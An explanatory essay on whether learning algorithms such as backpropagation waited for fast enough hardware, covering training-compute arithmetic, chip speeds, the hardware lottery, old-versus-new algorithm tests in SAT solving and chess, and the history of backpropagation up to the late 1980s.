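# Did AI algorithms have to wait for hardware fast enough to test them?

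## What it costs in computing to test a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm lets a computer get better at a task from examples or from trial and error, without a programmer writing out the rules. Four such ideas underlie most of today's artificial intelligence. Backpropagation works out how every part of a neural network should change to reduce the network's mistakes. Convolutional networks are neural networks designed for images. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. People often say all four existed before computers were fast enough to show how useful they were.

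The same history supports a forecast that if AI systems come to do the work of AI researchers, they may produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. The supply of computing power for experiments would then determine how fast AI progresses. Both the history and the forecast depend on how many calculations it takes to find out whether a learning algorithm works, which we can estimate with ordinary arithmetic.

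### One training run

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, organized as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a separate weight, which is one of the adjustable numbers. It then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels and the outputs are ten scores, one for each digit. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses.

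The error is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The usual way to lower it is stochastic gradient descent, which Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, describes as comparing the actual output with the desired one and then making small adjustments to the weights. Backpropagation finds the right direction to adjust every weight at once. A training run is the whole process of fitting the weights to the data, from the random start to the last adjustment.

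Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which are numbers with a decimal point. Adding or multiplying two of them is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second (FLOP/s), and the compute of a run or a project is the total number of FLOP it takes. The two are easy to confuse because older papers write "flops" for both.

The cost of a training run follows from what happens at each weight. When the network processes one example, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition: 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, since the computer has to send the error back through the weights to the earlier layers (2 FLOP per weight) and also calculate how much each weight contributed to it (another 2). That makes 6 FLOP per weight per example, and so

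training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training examples.

An example used twenty times in training counts twenty times. For language models, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The formula holds for dense networks, which use each weight in one multiplication per example. A convolutional network needs more computation than the formula gives because it reuses each weight at many places in an image. Some recent language models need less because they activate only part of their weights for each token.

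A small network for reading digits might take images of 20 by 20 pixels, which gives 400 inputs, and have a middle layer of 50 units and an output layer of 10. The first set of connections has 400 × 50 = 20,000 weights and the second has 50 × 10 = 500, for a total of 20,500. If the network trains on 10,000 images and goes through them 20 times, it processes 200,000 examples. At 6 FLOP per weight, each example takes 6 × 20,500 = 123,000 FLOP, and the whole run takes 123,000 × 200,000 = 24.6 billion FLOP. This is a slightly rough estimate because it leaves out the simple function at each unit and includes an error signal for the pixels, which is unnecessary because training doesn't adjust the pixels.

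The same calculation works for a much larger model. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP (10²³ is a 1 with 23 zeros). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³. People who compile such lists often start from the same rule, so the match is not independent confirmation, but it does show what the published figures mean.

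### Why a project needs many runs

Researchers learn little from training a network once. The rule above takes the number of units and the number of passes as given, but there is no theory for choosing these numbers in advance, or the size of each adjustment to the weights. A bad choice can make a good algorithm look useless. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights also end with different errors, so researchers must repeat runs to tell an improvement from luck.

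For the digit reader, a modest search might try five sizes for the middle layer, four sizes of adjustment and three random starts for each combination, which makes 60 runs. If they take as much computation on average as the run above, the search takes about 1.5 trillion FLOP. A fair comparison with an older method doubles that total, because the older method needs the same search.

All of this is experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas rather than to do the final training run of a released model or serve its users. On a late-1980s workstation with a measured speed of 1.1 million FLOP/s, one run of the digit reader takes about 6 hours and the search of 60 runs takes 15 days. On a 1998 PC measured at 69 million FLOP/s, the run takes 6 minutes and the search takes 6 hours.

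The difference grows when researchers use the results of each round of tests to decide what to try next. Ten rounds of 60 runs would take about five months on the workstation and two and a half days on the PC. Sixty workstations could shorten each round by doing its 60 runs at the same time, but each round would still have to wait for the results of the previous one.

Researchers save compute by testing on small networks and extrapolating to larger ones with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. In a typical scaling law, the error falls by a fixed fraction each time compute grows tenfold, so researchers can forecast the error of a large run from a few small ones. The forecast's accuracy depends on the pattern continuing beyond the runs used to fit the formula.

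### Why graphics chips

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has to run any program, from a spreadsheet to a web browser, so much of the chip is used for deciding which instruction comes next and keeping the data it needs nearby. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on a screen, uses far more of its area for arithmetic. It has hundreds or thousands of simple units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at the same time.

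Neural networks suit that layout. Dean explains that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) consists almost entirely of a few operations on tables of numbers, mainly matrix multiplication. In the digit reader, the 50 sums in the middle layer do not depend on one another, and neither do the sums for different images, so a GPU that handles 100 images together can spread 5,000 independent sums over its units. A program full of decisions, where each step needs the result of the one before, would leave most of the units idle.

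Dean gives two early measurements. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly twenty times faster by moving it to a GPU. In 2008 Rajat Raina and colleagues reported that particular algorithms that learn without labelled answers ran up to 72.6 times faster on a GPU than in the best CPU version. Nobody had designed the chips for this purpose. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it happens to suit the available hardware and software.

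Networks also work with less precise arithmetic. Many scientific programs need 32 or 64 binary digits (bits) for each number, while networks generally train well with 16. Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. In 2021, Dean wrote that training needed at least 16 bits in practice, but a finished network could run on as few as 4. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, now lists a speed for 4-bit training too.

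### How fast the machines have been

Manufacturers usually quote a peak speed, which no program will exceed. Dongarra (2001), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, calculates it by multiplying the number of additions and multiplications the machine can complete in one tick of its clock by the number of ticks per second. The GTX 580 gaming card, for example, has 512 arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per tick. Its clock ticks 1.544 billion times a second, so its peak speed is 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. The V100, a GPU for data centres, has 640 units for matrix arithmetic, each of which can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick. At 1.53 billion ticks a second, its peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s.

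The second-to-last column of the table shows how long each machine would take to do 10¹⁷ FLOP at peak speed. Training several notable networks of 2011 and 2012 took roughly that much computation.

| Machine | Peak speed, FLOP/s | Bits per number | Time for 10¹⁷ FLOP | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun 4/260, a workstation in use in 1989 | 3.3 million | 64 | 960 years | Dongarra |
| PC with a 333 MHz Pentium II, 1998 | 333 million | 64 | 9.5 years | Dongarra |
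| ASCI Red, fastest supercomputer of 1997 | 1.83 trillion | 64 | 15 hours | TOP500's *ASCI Red* |
| GeForce GTX 580, a gaming GPU in use in 2012 | 1.58 trillion | 32 | 18 hours | units × clock |
| Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU, 2017 | 125 trillion | 16 | 13 minutes | units × clock |
| Rubin GPU, 2026 | 4,000 trillion | 16 | 25 seconds | NVIDIA |

Real programs run slower than this, often because the arithmetic units are idle while data arrives from memory. Dongarra timed many machines on the standard task of solving a system of linear equations. The Sun reached 1.1 million FLOP/s, a third of its peak, and the Pentium II reached 69 million, about a fifth of its peak. Software accounts for part of the gap. A related chip, the 450 MHz Pentium II Xeon, reached 98 million FLOP/s on a small problem with unmodified code, and 295 million on a larger one when programmers could rewrite the method to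 suit the machine. Dongarra warns readers not to take such tables too seriously, and solving equations differs from training a network, so the times above are accurate to within a factor of several at best.

At 64 bits, a Rubin GPU peaks at 33 trillion FLOP/s, ten million times the Sun's speed. At 16 bits, it is 1.2 billion times as fast as the Sun. The difference, a factor of about 120, comes from using less precise numbers and circuits that only do matrix arithmetic. Both help neural networks but are of little use to programs that need exact results.

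ASCI Red and the gaming card have nearly the same peak speed, but ASCI Red was a 9,152-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory, and the card was a component that a student could buy. Whether the hardware for an idea existed in a given year therefore depends heavily on whether we mean the fastest machine in the world or the one on the researcher's desk.

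For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, Dean trained neural networks on many processors in parallel, convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would open up more interesting problems. He later estimated that this required about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that machines that powerful began to appear around 2008. The table roughly supports his estimate. The GTX 580 has 480,000 times the computing power of the Sun, even with the advantage of lower precision.

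### How fast the runs have grown

Training runs grow only partly because chips get faster. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It doubled about every 20 months until 2010, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every 6 months. They also see a separate group of very large models from big companies starting in late 2015, though they are not confident that this group is really distinct. These models began with 10 to 100 times as much training compute as the rest, and their compute doubled about every 10 months.

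The early trend is based on only 19 systems, and the plausible range for its doubling time is 17 to 29 months. It is consistent with researchers spending about the same amount over time and running larger experiments as chips improved. It cannot show whether they would have run even larger experiments if they could, because the trend would have looked the same if they had little faith in large networks.

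The faster growth has continued. Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models since 2010 gives growth of 4.7 times a year (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2). For the leading language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months.

Epoch AI lists the training compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, as 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a billion times more. In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. One Rubin GPU running at its 16-bit peak would need almost 4,000 years to repeat that run, and a hundred thousand working together at that rate would need two weeks.

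Most of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to its actual growth. Over five years, cheaper computing alone would have increased training compute less than tenfold, while growth of 5 times a year increases it about 3,000-fold.

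## What it means for an algorithm to wait on hardware

Given enough memory and time, a slow computer can run any learning algorithm. Whether an algorithm had to wait for faster hardware therefore depends on who wanted to use it, what they wanted to do, and how much time and money they had. One demonstration at a national laboratory takes far less computing than the years of trial and error needed to develop a method that students can use.

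### Four dates

We can test the claim by attaching four dates to an idea. The first is when somebody stated it precisely enough for a stranger to program it. The second is when some laboratory had enough computing power for one run large enough to impress people who doubted the idea. The third is when ordinary researchers had enough computing power to test the method, change it based on what they learned, and test it again many times. The fourth is when the field accepted the idea. Acceptance is the hardest to date, though the year when most entries in a major competition use a method is a reasonable marker.

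The second and third dates can be many years apart. ASCI Red was about as fast in 1997 as a gaming card of 2012, so for up to fifteen years the hardware for a run of 10¹⁷ FLOP existed, but hardly anyone working on neural networks could use it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected this to continue. The largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought their owners would keep them for physical simulations, which had no cheaper substitute.

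Slow machines do not explain why the field ignored an idea if ordinary researchers could already afford enough computing to test and revise it repeatedly. Nor did an idea wait on hardware if cheap, fast machines existed before anyone thought of it.

### What else an idea can wait for

A method usually needs several things besides a fast computer, so hardware explains a delay only while the method is ready and nothing else is missing. Suppose someone publishes a method in 1985, affordable hardware arrives in 2005, and the necessary data arrives in 2009. Faster chips in 1995 would not have helped the method succeed sooner, because it would still have lacked the data until 2009. If the hardware had arrived in 2012 instead, it would explain only the last three years of the 27-year delay.

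The most obvious alternative explanation is that neural networks lacked data. Dean estimates that computers became powerful enough for neural networks around 2008, but he adds in an interview for Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that larger data sets became available at about the same time. His experience therefore doesn't show which shortage had been holding neural networks back.

Software can also hold an idea back. Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery* that, until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. In her view, neural networks had no clearly suitable language until MATLAB in 1992, and no well-developed set of tools until the 2000s.

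An algorithm may also need know-how, such as how large the random starting weights should be. People mostly learn this by running experiments, so slow hardware can indirectly cause a lack of know-how. Other methods need a useful starting model. A program that learns from rewards makes no progress on a task it never completes, but the same algorithm may work well if it starts from a model that already succeeds occasionally.

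The last alternative is attention and funding. Moravec estimates that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). A machine that fast cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, but by the mid-1980s a $10,000 workstation could match it. Budgets had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so AI researchers got cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Moravec attributes this mainly to necessity, and partly to habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

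Moravec's account is hard to square with the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the training compute of milestone systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, which is a factor of about 260,000 over 30 years. However, Moravec describes the speed of the machines that most AI researchers had, while Sevilla and colleagues counted the total computation of a few notable learning systems. Both could be right if those systems ran for longer or on unusual machines, but neither estimate rests on much data.

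### Speed and fit

Two computers with the same peak speed can run the same method at very different rates, so hardware can be fast enough and still be the wrong kind. Hooker's essay is mainly about how a better idea can lose the hardware lottery because it does not suit the available machines. In one of her examples, a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Chips in general had hardly become faster in that year, but the second team used a kind that suited the work.

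Hooker argues that deep networks went decades without suitable hardware. A CPU fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, which the matrix multiplication in deep networks quickly fills. Companies built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but mostly for logic programming. The few neural-network chips had no consumer market to pay for the next version. She concludes that unsuitable hardware is a large part of why deep networks took about three decades to win acceptance after their main algorithms existed.

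Hooker's earliest example is the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 and that could in principle carry out any computation. Babbage never built it, in part because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. Even a very patient user had no machine to run a program on, so this is a purer case of missing hardware than any neural network. Vacuum tubes made such a machine practical during the Second World War, but according to Hooker, no continuous path led from Babbage's work to modern computing, and others had to rediscover his main concepts a century later. The right hardware in 1837 might have kept the idea from being lost.

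Physics limits how anyone can build a chip, so a method that works within those limits has a real advantage. That is one reply to the word "lottery", which suggests that different chips could easily have produced different winners. In the Latent Space interview, Dean gives the example of moving a number from the far side of a chip, which can take about 1,000 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying it takes about one. A method that fetches each weight for a single multiplication uses nearly all its energy moving data. If it processes 256 examples together, it can use each weight 256 times, and the energy for moving data falls to about 4 picojoules per multiplication. Any chip that keeps its memory apart from its arithmetic units has this problem, so methods based on large matrix multiplications would probably have done well on many designs besides the GPU.

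This reply explains why a method has to reuse its data, but it does not show that today's networks are the only good way to do so. Hooker points to capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe a feedback loop in which chips suit certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies build even more specialised chips for them. The two also give the opposing view, that neural networks won fairly because they improved so much with more computing.

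The fit between algorithms and hardware is now partly deliberate. Dean says chip designers at Google try to predict which computations researchers will want two to six years ahead, and researchers adapt their models to the chips they will have. That makes it even harder to judge an idea that nobody designed a chip for. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

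### Two tests

Two tests can help show whether an algorithm had to wait for faster hardware. One is to run the old method unchanged on new hardware, as Andrej Karpathy did with a digit-reading network from 1989. If the method now works well on its original data, its inventors lacked only a faster machine. If it barely improves, something else was missing. The other test is to run the new method using only as much compute as was available at the time. If it works, the old machines were good enough and people lacked the method. If it fails, the method probably needs modern hardware.

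In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both tests on programs for the satisfiability problem, which is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or show that none exist. They gave 200 formulas to three old and three modern programs on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per formula. The table shows how many formulas each program solved.

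| Programs | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001), siege (2003) | 73, 48, 37 | 76, 71, 93 |
| Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019), MapleSat (2019) | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |

On average, the old programs solved 53 formulas on the old computer and 80 on the modern one, while the modern programs solved 94 on the old computer. New hardware alone therefore added 27 formulas and new algorithms alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of that improvement required both, so it is pointless to ask how much of the total was due to hardware.

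The averages also hide large differences between programs. On hardware twenty years newer, Grasp solved three more formulas, while siege went from 37 to 93. In the first test, siege looks like it was waiting for faster hardware, and Grasp does not. Fichte and colleagues warn that other formulas or programs might give different results.

In operations research, the gains from better algorithms also vary by problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a comparison between programs from around 2001 and 2020 for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Hardware made them 20 times faster. Better algorithms made them a further 9 times faster on ordinary linear programming problems, and a further 50 times faster on problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

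Chess ratings make the comparison more precise. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Over that period, a good home computer became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, but the old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one. With 8 times as much, it closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the same test against a much older program, Rebel 6.0, so that test gave no usable measurement.

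Chess gives a more striking result on the second test. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern Stockfish would play at Deep Blue's level on a 486, a desktop processor of 1994. By that estimate, desktop computers were fast enough to play at that level three years before Deep Blue won, but no one had written a good enough program. Chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so they would do worse in this test.

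Programmers tune their work to the machines they have, so both tests put the program at a disadvantage by running it on a different machine. The inventors of an old method would have changed it if they had owned a faster computer, and a modern method might do better on an old computer after some adjustment. Nobody knew how large this effect was in chess, and *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments to measure it. The second test will also miss any improvement that only helps in large runs.

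### A recipe sent back in time

Even when a modern method runs well on an old machine, people at the time may have had no practical way of finding it. Suppose a researcher in 1990 receives a letter with a complete recipe for a neural network: the layers, the starting weights, the size of each adjustment and the training data. The run takes three days on her workstation and works, so the hardware of 1990 was good enough to use the method. But if the people who wrote the letter needed 1,000 attempts to find the recipe, the same search on her workstation, at three days per attempt, would have taken about eight years.

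Say she needs two hours after each run to study the result and change the program. With three-day runs she can do about two experiments a week, or 100 in a 50-week working year, so 1,000 experiments take ten years. On a machine 216 times as fast, each run takes 20 minutes. An experiment then takes 2 hours and 20 minutes including her work, so she can do 17 in a 40-hour week, or about 850 a year, and finish all 1,000 in about 14 months.

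The machine became 216 times faster, but the number of experiments grew only 8.5-fold, because most of each cycle is now her own work. The gain is much larger when the computer can do many runs without her. If she tests each idea with an automatic search of 60 runs, the slow machine takes 180 days per idea and the fast one takes 20 hours. If she has enough ideas, she can go from testing two a year to testing one every working day, or about 250 a year.

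A method can be usable on old hardware and still go undiscovered until new hardware makes the search for it fast enough. Luck, good theory or a laboratory with many machines could shorten that search, so the wait is less certain than when even a single run is impractical. Slow experiments can also drive researchers and funders away from a field, even if its designs are elegant. *Path Dependencies in Compute* makes this argument about spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do.

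### Whether progress follows computing power

Some researchers have made the much broader claim that progress in AI as a whole follows the growth of computing power. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec, then at Stanford, compared computers with animal nervous systems and found them about a million times too weak. He thought this was distorting the field by leading researchers to look for clever methods that needed little computation, often with no evidence that such methods existed. He compared this to designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles, when with a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly and the refinements can come later. He thought more computing power would also let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and use the results to improve them.

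The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers prefer to build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs. His examples include chess, Go and a 1970s speech-recognition competition, in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

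Sutton's claim is about which kinds of methods win, and it leaves open whether any particular algorithm already existed and lacked only fast enough hardware. In his account, computation became plentiful and researchers also found a good way to use it. He does not say how long they would have taken to find it if they had had fast computers from the start.

Measurements support a weaker version of the thesis. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computers and programs improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement computing power caused. The paper also found that each equal step in performance required multiplying the computing power. Where that pattern holds, a researcher with a thousandth of the computing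 power is a few steps behind, and can often see early on whether a method is promising.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, raised the main objection to the thesis in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, his reply to Moravec's essay later in May 1976. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He accepted that the shortest path there might include Moravec's millionfold increase, but he called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

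McCarthy also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a computer of the day would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force method for vision if he knew one. This is a fair demand for a single demonstration, but it doesn't address Moravec's point about comparing schemes by experiment. At 44 hours per picture, a laboratory could process fewer than 200 pictures a year, which is very few for finding out what is wrong with a program.

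## Backpropagation, from 1970 to 2010

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described backpropagation in 1970. A paper in *Nature* made it famous in 1986, and in 2010 a plain network trained with it set a record for reading handwritten digits. People were slow to apply the method to neural networks, and it then took a long time to beat rival methods. Slow computers had much more to do with the second delay than with the first.

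### The algorithm on three weights

A simple example is a network with two inputs, one output and one hidden unit between them. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the right answer is 2. The weights from the inputs to the hidden unit are 0.4 and −0.2, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 2. The hidden unit applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used this kind of unit in their 1986 *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and defined the error as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer.

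Running the network forwards takes three steps:

1. The hidden unit's sum is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5.
2. The output is 2 × 0.5 = 1.
3. The error is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

The backward pass finds the derivative of the error with respect to each quantity, which is how fast the error changes as that quantity increases. It starts at the output:

1. For the output, the derivative is 1 − 2 = −1, so a slightly higher output would lower the error.
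2. For the output weight, it is −1 times the number that the weight multiplied: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. For the hidden unit's output, it is −1 times the weight in between: −1 × 2 = −2.
4. For the hidden unit's sum, it is −2 times the slope of the sigmoid, which at this point is 0.25: −2 × 0.25 = −0.5.
5. For the two input weights, it is −0.5 times their inputs: −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and −0.5 × 2 = −1.

The derivatives for all three weights are negative, so the weights should go up. If we raise each by a tenth of the size of its derivative, they become 0.45, −0.1 and 2.05. The output rises to 1.15 and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.36. In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several others, and the algorithm adds up the contributions to its derivative from each of them.

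A simpler way to get the same derivatives is to change one weight slightly and run the network again. Raising the second input weight from −0.2 to −0.19 lowers the error by about 0.01, which agrees with the derivative of −1. But this takes a separate run for every weight. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, once built a learning machine that estimated one derivative per cycle this way, according to a description in the online history *Backstory of Backpropagation*.

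Backpropagation gets all the derivatives from one backward pass because it reuses the results from later layers. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that for calculations using only additions and multiplications, the method takes three times as many multiplications as the original calculation, however many inputs there are. That agrees with the 6 FLOP per weight for training and 2 for running the network forwards. The main drawback is that the computer has to keep the results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass needs them.

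For the digit reader with 20,500 weights, changing one weight at a time would have taken 20,501 forward runs per example, while backpropagation needs about as much computation as three. By the first method, the training run that took 6 hours on a late-1980s workstation would have taken almost five years. Backpropagation sped up training far more than the next decade of faster chips, which made the run about 60 times faster.

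### Who found it, and when

Control engineers were already calculating backwards in this way around 1960 to find how changing the controls at each moment would affect the end of a trajectory. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long argued that the field gives credit to the wrong people, lists Henry Kelley (1960), Arthur Bryson (1961) and Stuart Dreyfus (1962) in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*. Griewank adds a chemical engineering group that used the method around 1965, and engineers who used it to optimise electronic circuits.

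Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors. Each step of a long calculation introduces a small error, and he wanted to know how much each one affects the final result. This is mathematically the same as asking how much each weight affects a network's error. He told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park in 1970. His 1970 master's thesis was in Finnish, and he published some of the results in English only in 1976. He did not present the method as a way to get derivatives with little computation, and few people noticed it until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. The thesis included working Fortran code but, as Schmidhuber acknowledges in *Who invented backpropagation?*, did not mention neural networks.

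Paul Werbos came to backpropagation through a theory of intelligence. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos (1990) writes that he first presented the 	idea to the Harvard faculty in 1972 and first applied it in practice in 1974, when he fitted a model to predict nationalism and social communications. Schmidhuber describes the discussion of neural networks in Werbos's 1974 thesis as preliminary, and counts a 1982 paper, *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis*, as the first application to neural networks. Its abstract lists "neuron modelling" among the uses.

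David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method in 1982 without knowing of Werbos's work. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in a report dated September 1985, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, and then in a *Nature* paper published on 9 October 1986. In the *Nature* paper, they credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants independently. Hinton has often received credit for the invention, but when Schmidhuber objected to a prize citation, Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation" (Synced, *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, 2020).

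Hooker's essay gives different dates, with backpropagation invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. The 1976 date is that of the English version of the 1970 thesis, the 1988 date is two years after the *Nature* paper, and Griewank's account does not include the 1963 paper. The choice of date affects her argument, because she writes that four decades passed between the first paper on backpropagation and the use of graphics chips for neural networks. Neural network researchers knew the method for only about two of those decades.

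### Why it took until 1986

The experiments in the *Nature* paper were tiny. In one, a network learned to tell whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical. It had two hidden units and 17 weights, including an adjustable constant for each unit, and it went through all 64 possible rows 1,425 times. Training took about 9.3 million FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per example, or less than ten seconds on the late-1980s workstation.

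The larger experiment used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the right relatives. It had about 630 weights and trained on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times, after which it also got the other four right. One hidden unit had learned to separate the English from the Italians, and another to encode a person's generation, although the input included neither nationality nor generation. That run comes to 567 million FLOP, or about nine minutes on the workstation.

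The million-instruction-per-second computers that Moravec describes could have run both experiments in the 1960s. If each FLOP took ten instructions, the symmetry experiment would have taken a minute and a half and the family-tree experiment an hour and a half. Computer time was scarce, so a student would have struggled to get dozens of such runs, but a laboratory could have found out whether the method worked.

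Minsky later disagreed, saying in a 1991 interview quoted in *Backstory of Backpropagation* that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" because the method typically took 100,000 repetitions. That number is about right, since the two *Nature* experiments took 91,200 and 150,000. On a small network, though, 100,000 repetitions took minutes or hours. Minsky also thought the method could not learn anything difficult and would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though much better weights exist.

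A better explanation for the delay is that most researchers were using units that backpropagation cannot train. Following a model of the brain from 1943, they assumed that a neuron is either on or off, so their units jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump. In step 4 of the example, the 0.25 would become 0, and the input weights would get no signal. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who built learning machines at Stanford in the early 1960s, spent years trying to train two layers at once. Widrow said afterwards that they would have been very glad to have something like backpropagation, but no one then knew about smooth units.

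Werbos did know, but he couldn't get anyone interested. By his own account, Minsky told him that everybody knew neurons produced ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. His Harvard committee first doubted that the method would work, then found it too simple for a doctorate. Many people also overestimated how much computation it needed. In 1982 the mathematician Philip Wolfe, quoted by Griewank, complained of a common misconception that getting the derivatives for *n* variables takes *n* + 1 times as much computation as the calculation itself. Anyone who believed that would have thought large networks hopeless on any computer of the time.

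Even the people who made backpropagation famous hesitated for about three years. When Rumelhart described it to Hinton in 1982, Hinton argued that it would get stuck in local minima and went to work on Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off at random. Terence Sejnowski, who worked on them with him, soon found backpropagation about ten times faster. Hinton returned to it only after trying for more than a year to improve the Boltzmann machine. None of his students would program backpropagation, so he did it himself in a weekend.

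With faster machines, researchers might have settled the argument about local minima sooner, because they could not settle it by theory and needed many runs to learn how often networks got stuck. Rumelhart and colleagues could only report that, in their experience with many tasks, networks very rarely got stuck in a bad minimum, and that adding a few connections usually fixed the problem. Otherwise, hardware explains little of the delay before 1986. The computers were good enough for the experiments that convinced people, and several people had invented the method without finding an audience for it.

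### What the machines of the 1980s could train

After 1986, researchers wanted networks for real tasks, which needed much more computation. One of the best known was Sejnowski's NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text and appeared on prime-time television. It had 18,629 weights, and people told Sejnowski that was far too many for it to work on new words. At 6 FLOP per weight, the late-1980s workstation could process about ten examples a second for a network that size, or 850,000 a day. That was enough for a demonstration, but with a thousand times as many weights, the workstation would have processed fewer than a thousand examples a day.

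Backpropagation suits parallel machines, as Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out in 1986, and several groups tried to build them. The most ambitious was the Connection Machine, made by Thinking Machines, a company Danny Hillis co-founded in 1983. In 2016, Hillis said in Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong* that people did use it for neural networks, but it was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". He added that he was off by a factor of a thousand, maybe a million. Customers used the machine to look for oil and design aeroplanes instead.

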